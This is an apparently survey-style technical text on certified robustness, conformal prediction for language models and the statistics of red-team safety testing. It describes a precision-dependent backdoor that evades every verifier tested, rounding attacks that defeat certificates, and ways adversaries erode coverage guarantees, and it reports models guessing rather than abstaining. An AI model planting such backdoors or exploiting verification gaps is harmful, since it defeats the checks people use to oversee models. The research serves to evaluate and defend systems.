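Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results. They attacked pictures whose brightness they had adjusted. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein attacked unaltered test pictures. Their method finds the shortest direction to the decision boundary, moves that way to the edge of the certified radius, and tries thousands of neighboring floating-point numbers.

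For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary, so no attack inside it should work. Jin and colleagues tested an attack on classifiers that separate pairs of handwritten digits. It succeeded on up to 23.24% of pictures when ordinary software measured the size of the change, but on at most 0.16% when they ruled out rounding errors in that measurement. Many of the successes therefore depended on an error in measuring the change as well as one in the certificate.

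The attack also worked on small neural networks under the more lenient measurement. The verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 2.6% of the attacked images, and a verifier based on a commercial optimization program wrongly certified 15.83%. Against randomized smoothing, the attack's success rate reached 21.11%, though the stated chance of a false certificate was 0.1%.

The errors are often tiny. In one example, the radius was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small safety margin does not always solve the problem, because the researchers could construct linear classifiers that needed a margin larger than 0.1. Interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

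That repair makes the radius correct for the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed program may behave differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploit differences in how computers calculate the same sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 because the computer has no room to store the added 1, while in 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. A single unit that calculates this sum can therefore switch on a hidden behavior depending on which arithmetic the computer uses.

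The researchers built this switch into a digit classifier, which was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed the backdoor. All ten also missed a second backdoor that depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers, although none of the computing setups the researchers tried triggered it.

Someone has to plant such a backdoor, so it mainly threatens people who verify a network they didn't build. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier would have to follow the precision, rounding and order of operations of the deployed program. That is feasible if the program always performs its calculations in the same order, but programs on parallel hardware often don't.

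### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal and colleagues accept that attackers don't have to respect an ℓp limit. Like Carlini and colleagues, they defend robustness within that limit as a minimum requirement, at least for models in security-critical uses. A change too small for people to notice carries no information about the right answer, so a model that responds to it is relying on something irrelevant. They compare this to a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Larger models and datasets haven't removed this sensitivity to small changes.

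They also argue that nobody can formally specify the broader property people want, that pictures with the same meaning get the same answer. A second network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, and the certificate would then be worthless. An ℓp distance is crude, but it can be calculated without trusting another model. Methods developed for it also work for other changes, such as rotation.

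Before deployment, certified accuracy gives something testing alone cannot, a lower bound on accuracy that holds even against attack methods not yet invented. Ordinary statistical methods extend this bound from the test set to new pictures. For example, if certified accuracy is 65% on 10,000 random test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 63.8%.

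After deployment, a system can check each input and abstain or call a person when it can't certify the answer. An attacker can still cause many abstentions, but can't change a certified answer without exceeding the limit. Checking each input requires a fast certifier, which is why Mangal and colleagues favor Lipschitz networks.

The lower bound depends on an assumption, described as mild, that the correct answer stays the same within ε of each picture and that pictures from different classes are at least 2ε apart. The altered horses suggest that this fails for some CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 8/255. The assumption is more likely to hold at a smaller ε, but the certificate then covers a smaller range of changes to each picture.

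The argument about minimum requirements also leaves out the loss of accuracy. Certified training at 8/255 lowered the ordinary accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in Melis's study by almost 20 percentage points. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss isn't inevitable. They point to a theorem that if the classes are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound. They admit that the theorem doesn't show how to train a network to match that function. Until someone finds a way, a developer whose users are mostly honest has good reason to choose the more accurate model.

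### Which objections concern the mathematics

Only faults in the certifier or its arithmetic make a certificate false. A single adversarial example inside the certified radius proves the error, and rewording the certificate would not fix it. Engineers can repair these faults by verifying the code and tracking rounding errors, but this slows the calculations and limits them to smaller networks.

The theorems are still true, but the mismatch of distances makes them less useful. Clearer labels would help a buyer see that an ℓ2 certificate offers almost no protection against small changes to every pixel. Protection against stickers or rotation would still require new proofs.

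The objection that attacked inputs can have certificates is almost entirely about presentation, since no theorem rules this out once the limit on the attacker is stated, but it is not trivial. Mangal's theorem is stated without qualification, that a certified input is not an adversarial example, and the limit appears only in the surrounding text and the proof. Even an accurately labeled certificate may mean little to a buyer because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary pictures are.

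Their prediction that certificates will make people careless is less well supported. They rely mainly on an analogy with differential privacy, a method for limiting what published data reveal about individuals. Researchers have studied how users understand differential privacy's guarantees, but few organizations use certified classifiers, so there has been little chance to observe the same effect there.

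Cullen and colleagues also want developers to keep certificates confidential. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can use certified radii to find smaller adversarial changes. Secrecy would help against outsiders who can only query a system, but an attacker with the model's weights could still calculate the radii.

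## Conformal prediction compared with raw confidence scores

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees a minimum coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer. A robustness certificate gives no such guarantee about correctness. The usual alternative to conformal prediction is a confidence score, a number that is meant to show how likely an answer is to be right but has not been proved to match how often it is.

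### Heuristic measures of confidence

Most classifiers give each class a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become about 84%, 11% and 4%. A developer might accept any answer with a probability above 90% and send the rest to a person. But a softmax probability of 90% doesn't mean the model is right 90% of the time. Kotla and Kotla (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that when a model assigns a probability of 70%, it may be wrong half the time or only a tenth of the time.

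A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues (2017) tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, improves calibration by dividing every score by a number T before the softmax step. With T = 2, the same three scores become 63%, 23% and 14%. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out cases. Because the same T applies to every input, the model can remain overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others.

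Developers can also ask a language model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Self-consistency uses the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If four of five answers mean "Paris" and one means "Lyon", the entropy is about 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy is zero, even when the answer is wrong.

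*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on math problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each method predicted whether the model could solve a problem in at least one of five attempts. The paper scored these predictions by macro F1, which gives solvable and unsolvable problems equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect predictions. Asking the untrained model whether it could solve the problem scored only 0.51, because models tend to overestimate what they can do. Semantic entropy scored 0.75, the lowest probability of any token in one answer scored 0.76, and self-consistency scored 0.78.

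Reinforcement learning raised the model's self-assessment score to 0.80 without reducing its ability to solve problems. Fine-tuning it on "can solve" and "can't solve" labels lowered the score to 0.41, and the model kept only 13% of its original problem-solving performance.

### How often leading models guess

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, models answer factual questions and may decline when they don't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly:

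wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rates below come from that benchmark's leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
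| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of its responses were wrong and about 9% were partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 out of 21), although only about 13% of its definite answers were wrong (12 out of 91).

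Models guess partly because most tests reward it. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. Training can reduce guessing. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a lower rate on the benchmark doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the model will guess on other questions.

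### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any confidence score into a set with guaranteed coverage. It needs a trained model and n calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose a score that is higher when an answer fits the model's prediction less well, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
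2. Calculate the score of the true answer in each of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose a target coverage of 1 − α and calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest calibration score.
4. For a new case, return every answer with a score of at most τ.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A picture that the model rates as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox gets the set {cat, dog}. A clearer picture that it rates as 95% cat gets only {cat}.

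The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this. The proof is short:

1. Put the new case's true answer together with the calibration answers and rank all n + 1 scores. Suppose there are no ties.
2. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
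3. If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so it is no higher than τ and the set contains the true answer. If its rank is above k, at least k calibration scores are below it, and the set misses the true answer.
4. The coverage is therefore exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model will need large prediction sets to reach the target coverage.

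With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score and the coverage is 90/100, or exactly 90%. This 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The coverage from one particular set follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in six gives a threshold that covers less than 87% of future cases. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

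High coverage requires much more data. For 99.9% coverage, k = 0.999(n + 1), and k can't exceed n because there are only n scores, so n must be at least 999. With fewer cases, the procedure has to return every possible answer. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single unusual case determines it. About one in twenty calibration sets of this size gives a miss rate above 0.3%, three times the target.

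### When the average hides a badly served group

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Suppose a diagnostic system covers 94% of cases in a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients, and 54% of cases in the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so the system meets a 90% target but misses the right diagnosis for almost half of the smaller group.

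Small sets can also mislead users who assume that a set with one answer is right 90% of the time. The theorem only limits misses across all sets to 10% of cases, so if half of all sets contain one answer, up to 20% of those answers could be wrong.

Developers can repair coverage for groups they know about by calculating a separate threshold for each. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, at least 9 for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. This method does not protect groups that nobody thought to define.

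Ideally, coverage would hold for every individual input, a property called conditional coverage. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber et al., 2021), building on earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, showed that no method can usefully provide this for every possible distribution. If inputs vary continuously, a new input has a region around it so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains nothing from it. The data would look the same whether the true answer in that region were "cat" or "truck". To guarantee 90% coverage there in both situations, a method has to include each answer at least 90% of the time. The same applies to every class, so a classifier with ten classes would return about nine of them on average.

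### Distribution shift and attackers

Exchangeability fails when future cases differ from the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) develops weighted conformal prediction, which restores the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed. It weights each calibration case by how common that kind of input is in use relative to calibration.

For example, night photographs might make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the photographs in use. Each night photograph gets a weight of 5, and each day photograph a weight of about 0.56. The unequal weights make the threshold less stable, and 1,000 calibration cases carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. The developer also has to know the true mix, and the relationship between photographs and answers has to be the same in use as in calibration.

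Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this knowledge. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès update the allowed miss rate after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target α of 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed miss rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The actual miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within about 0.9 points after 10,000.

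This limit holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an opponent. But the system has to learn the true answer after each prediction, and many systems don't. It can also reach the target by returning every possible answer for a while, so an opponent can make the prediction sets useless without violating the guarantee.

Without such updating, an attacker can reduce coverage without altering any input. A system with 90% coverage misses the true answer in about 10% of ordinary cases. An attacker who learns which kinds of cases those are can submit only those, and coverage falls to zero. Kotla and Kotla likewise list adversarial inputs among the cases that violate exchangeability.

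Randomized smoothing can protect coverage against small changes to the input. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler et al., 2022) applies it to the conformal score. This limits how far a small change can shift the score, so raising the threshold by that amount preserves coverage even under the worst such change. Yan and colleagues (2024) found that the practical version ignored errors from estimating the score by sampling and tended to produce large prediction sets. The method also assumes that the original inputs are exchangeable, so it covers an attacker who slightly alters ordinary cases but not one who selects hard ones.

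### Sets of tokens and sets of answers

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so next-token prediction is classification with a very large number of classes. Kotla and Kotla built prediction sets for Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, by adding tokens from most to least probable until their total probability passed a calibrated threshold. For a coverage target of 90%, the threshold was 98.47%. Reaching it required many tokens with tiny probabilities, and the average set contained 847 tokens.

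Removing tokens that never had a meaningful probability in a separate sample reduced the sets and left 55,721 tokens. Applying a temperature of 0.1 also reduced the sets, because it concentrates probability on the leading tokens.

| Method | Coverage | Average set | Median set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal sets | 91.2% | 847 tokens | 612 tokens |
| Rare tokens removed | 90.8% | 142 tokens | 98 tokens |
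| Temperature of 0.1 | 76.4% | 3.1 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Both changes | 89.7% | 4.3 tokens | 3 tokens |

A set of four tokens is more useful than one of 847, but the results cast doubt on the guarantee. Changing the temperature should not break it, because that changes only the score, and the theorem holds for any score fixed before calibration. With 3,000 calibration cases and 2,000 test cases, measured coverage should almost always be within about 2 points of the target, so a result of 76.4% means the procedure differed somewhere from the one in the theorem. Kotla and Kotla also chose the temperature that gave the smallest sets on the calibration cases, which weakens the guarantee further, so the 89.7% is better treated as a test result than as a proved limit.

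Even a valid token set guarantees little about whether the completed sentence is true. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three could each lead to a true sentence or a false one.

Complete answers are harder to cover because nobody can list all possible sentences. Researchers usually sample several answers and select a set from them, but the set can't contain a right answer if none of the samples is right. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resulting minimum miss rate from the calibration questions. If the samples contain no right answer for 200 of 999 questions, the minimum is about 20%, so the method can't guarantee 90% coverage.

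*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) makes the system abstain when it can't meet the target. Otherwise it calibrates how many answers to sample and how uncertain an answer can be before the system discards it. With a 5% allowance for misses at each stage, sampling and discarding, the combined limit is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 9.75%. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, five open models had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%, so the bound was fairly tight. On another collection, CoQA, the sampling stage needed a 25% allowance, which raised the combined limit to 28.75%. Llama-3.1-8B had a miss rate of 23.5% there.

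*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the coverage target and instead lets a set contain a special answer meaning "everything else". Users often ask for 90% coverage from models that produce a right answer within a few samples only 60–70% of the time. Even at 70%, at least a fifth of the sets must include "everything else" to reach 90% coverage. Those sets always cover the right answer but give the user no information. The method reduces their number by sampling more where another sample is likely to reveal a new answer, but it can't eliminate them without a better model or more samples.

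### Conformal factuality and risk control

A long answer can mix true and false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a method that splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then uses the conformal quantile of these values as the threshold for new answers. At a target of 90%, a new filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim.

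The requirement that every claim be true is hard to meet in long answers. If each of ten claims is independently true 97% of the time, the whole answer is free of errors only 74% of the time. The filter also removes true claims that score lower than a false one. For example, if it removes a false claim that scores 0.6, it must also remove a true claim that scores 0.4.

Mohri and Hashimoto's method reached 80–90% correctness in tests on biographies, general questions and math problems while keeping most of the original text. But an empty answer counts as correct, so an answer can meet the guarantee without being useful. Li and colleagues object that filtering can leave answers overly vague or less informative.

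Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, identified two weaknesses in earlier conformal filtering. The guarantee held only on average, so reliability could vary by topic, and imperfect scores led the filter to delete many accurate claims. Their version accounts for the topic and accepts a lower probability of correctness where the usual target would remove too much. Users then get more text, but the guarantee is weaker for some answers than for others.

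In a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can also leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) presents a method that keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on also remain. The paper reports 90% factuality by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, instead keep only the steps before the first suspicious one. In one example, a boy has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is what share of his cards are now water cards. The model correctly calculated the original total of 90 and the 32 remaining water cards, but then gave the new total as 104 without subtracting the 8 lost cards. That step had a risk score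 of 0.473, above the calibrated threshold of 0.156, so the method kept only the first two steps. A second attempt from those steps reached the right answer, 33%.

Their guarantee uses conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of failure. The failure must become no less likely as the threshold λ rises, as when a higher threshold keeps more steps. For n calibration cases, the method chooses the largest λ that satisfies

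(1 + number of calibration failures at λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, the method allows at most four calibration failures. The proof uses a second, hypothetical threshold, the highest at which at most five of the 100 cases fail when the new case is included. The chosen threshold can't be higher than this one, because the new case can add only one failure. The new case therefore fails only if it is among the five or fewer that fail at the hypothetical threshold. By exchangeability, the chance of this is at most 5%.

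At 5% risk, Cheung and colleagues kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% when they could only accept or reject a whole chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they kept 81.6% compared with 77.9%, though the margins of error overlap. The score must be fixed before calibration, and the guarantee covers only errors that the annotators marked. If another language model labeled the steps and missed a mistake, the certified part can contain the same kind of mistake.

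### Abstaining from uncertain answers

Many applications need a system that either gives one answer or abstains. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, point out that a threshold chosen by intuition doesn't guarantee any error rate among the answers the system returns. Researchers have bounded three quantities that are easy to confuse.

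One kind of guarantee limits the joint probability that the model answers and is wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute such a guarantee to earlier work by Yadkori and colleagues, but consider it less useful in practice. If the limit is 5% and the model answers only 20% of questions, up to a quarter of its answers may be wrong.

Xu and colleagues first guarantee how often the model will answer, then derive a lower bound on its accuracy when it does:

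accuracy when answering ≥ [(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))] × (c/n)

Here c is the number of calibration questions the model got right, 1 − α is the share of questions it should answer, and 1 − β is the guaranteed share of correct answers it keeps. If the model is right on half of 999 questions, answers half of them, and keeps 80% of its correct answers, the formula gives about 80% accuracy. Averaged over six datasets, the method was 75% accurate when it answered, the best result among those compared.

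The proof has a gap because it treats c/n, the accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, c/n has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A lucky calibration set would make the stated bound too high.

Dong and Shinnou bound the error rate among returned answers directly. For each candidate threshold, they count the errors among the accepted calibration answers and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They then choose the highest threshold whose limit is below the target. Their theorem requires the candidate thresholds to be fixed in advance and corrects for how many there are. The algorithm printed in the paper instead tries every observed score and omits the correction.

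The difference can change the decision. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers, 50 of them wrong, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. With 100 candidate thresholds, the correct limit is

0.05 + √(ln(100/0.05) / 2,000) = 11.2%

so the threshold fails. Without the correction the limit is 8.9%, and the algorithm accepts it. A developer who copied the printed version would therefore have a tuned heuristic instead of the guarantee in the theorem.

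### People and robots that use the sets

A set with several answers is useful only if someone can choose well from it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a preregistered randomized controlled trial in which people did classification tasks with a model's help. Some saw conformal sets, which were larger when the model was less certain, and others saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. People were more accurate with the conformal sets.

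This is good evidence that sets of varying size help people, but less clear evidence that the guarantee does. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, so the benefit came from showing which cases were uncertain. A tuned probability threshold also produces sets of varying size, and the comparison with fixed-size sets doesn't show whether threshold sets would have helped as much.

Other experiments had mixed results. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that on easy images people did no better with conformal sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes did worse. Conformal sets helped with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell et al., 2025) found that conformal sets could widen the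 gap in human accuracy between groups. Giving each group the same coverage made this worse, because the model needed larger sets for the harder group, and larger sets are less helpful. Making set sizes similar across groups reduced the gap.

Robots can use the size of a conformal prediction set to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) has a language model propose several possible next actions and assign each a probability. If a person says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the set may contain an action for each bowl. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks the person to choose if it contains more.

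The guarantee suits this use well because the robot asks for help instead of guessing when the set contains several actions. If the person always picks the right action and the robot carries it out correctly, a task fails only when the set omits the right action. The coverage rate is then also a minimum rate of task success. In the researchers' tests, the robots needed 10–24% less help than with other methods at similar success rates. The guarantee requires future homes and instructions to resemble those used for calibration.

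### Deployments and tuned thresholds

*The Washington Post* used conformal methods to put uncertainty ranges around its live estimates of uncounted votes in the 2020 US presidential election (Cherian and Bronner, 2020). The calibration cases were places that had already reported their results. Those places can differ from the ones that report late, so exchangeability is questionable while votes are still being counted, which is when people want the forecast. For language models, the evidence for the methods above comes from benchmarks, not from products in use.

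A tuned threshold often works as well as a conformal one. Suppose a developer has 10,000 held-out cases and wants 90% coverage. Simple tuning would pick the 9,000th smallest score as the threshold, while the conformal procedure uses the 9,001st. The resulting sets are almost identical, and by the same exchangeability argument, the tuned threshold has a coverage of 9,000/10,001, or 89.99%. If cases change over time, both thresholds need monitoring and fresh data.

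The conformal rule matters more when calibration data are scarce or the target is strict. With 99 calibration cases and a coverage target of 99.9%, a developer tuning by hand might set the threshold at the largest score, since it covers every case. The expected miss rate would then be 1%, ten times the intended rate. The conformal procedure instead returns every possible answer, which shows that 99 cases are too few.

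## What red-team results can bound

Red-teaming can also produce a guaranteed bound from a limited number of cases. Testers try to make a system misbehave, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. More often, they report only an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. If 5 of 100 harmful requests get a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%.

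The interval applies to future requests only if the test prompts are independent random draws from the same population. This condition is slightly stronger than the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires.

### The bound after no failures

The calculation starts from how bad a model could be and still pass. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

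(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all 520 has a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about 1 in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answer, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. When there are some failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. One failure in 520 prompts raises the limit to about 0.9%.

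The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. A model with a true failure rate above 0.57% would pass all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that a model that passed is below the limit, because that also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before the test. If a developer tested 20 models, each with a true failure rate of 0.57%, one would pass on average.

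The bound also covers only the failures that the testers detect. If the judge, often another language model, misses half of the harmful answers, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles to about 1.15%.

### Small failure rates and many attempts

A low failure rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

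1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

A clean result on AdvBench can't rule out a failure rate of 0.57%, at which an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds 99.7% of the time. To limit this attacker's chance of success to 5%, testers would have to show that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 20,000, which takes some 58,000 prompts without a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repetition affected five small open models. They used 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, which are special wording to get around a model's safety training. They took each model's most predictable answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

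| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more after 1,000 answers per request.

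Judge errors could inflate these figures. A judge that flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would, on average, flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of the requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How many prompts a claim needs

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change people's beliefs. Suppose they are deciding between two possibilities, that a model fails on a share p of prompts or that it fails half as often. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

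Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p = 1% and 520 prompts, Λ is 0.07, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 7% after a pass. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. Passing is weak evidence for either rate when harm is this rare, because both models would usually pass.

The table gives the number of independent prompts that Kaur calculates for several standards. The columns show the higher of the two rates.

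| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of passing a model with that rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

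How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both harm rates start out equally likely, the result has to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough if the higher rate is 1 in 100 but less than a quarter of the number needed if it is 1 in 1,000. If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

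These numbers depend partly on the choice of a safer model that fails half as often. If the safer model never failed, each change in the odds would take about half as many prompts.

Kaur's formula also supports a limited defense of benchmarks. If a worse model has a harm rate of 1% and a better one has half that, they would fail 5.2 and 2.6 times on average over 520 prompts. A clean result and a single failure would therefore both favor the better model, though the clean result is stronger evidence. A single failure would favor the worse model only if its harm rate were below about 0.27%, with the better model's rate still half that.

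Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need 3,679 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%, so a safety ranking based on AdvBench would usually miss this difference.

### Related prompts

People often write many test prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The prompts are then not independent, and the test contains less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

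effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 1.9%.

Kaur warns that putting this number into the formula for independent prompts gives only an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from family to family. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%. In the extreme case, where each family passes or fails as a whole, 520 prompts from 20 templates count as 20 prompts and the limit is 14%.

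Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and found four prompts with at least one answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate for the 1,640 answers because Anthropic didn't report how many were harmful.

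### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Skilled red-teamers adjust each message based on the model's last answer. An expert who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. A second trial needs a different expert, or a fresh start with no shared information.

Bounds from expert red-teaming are very loose. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the next campaign's chance of success is 45%, however many messages each campaign contained. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 failed campaigns.

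Failed campaigns can still be strong evidence if people know how well the method separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts to match this. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, a failure to break the model reduces the odds that it is unacceptable by only a third, and five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. A red team's failures are therefore not always informative, even if its success rate is high.

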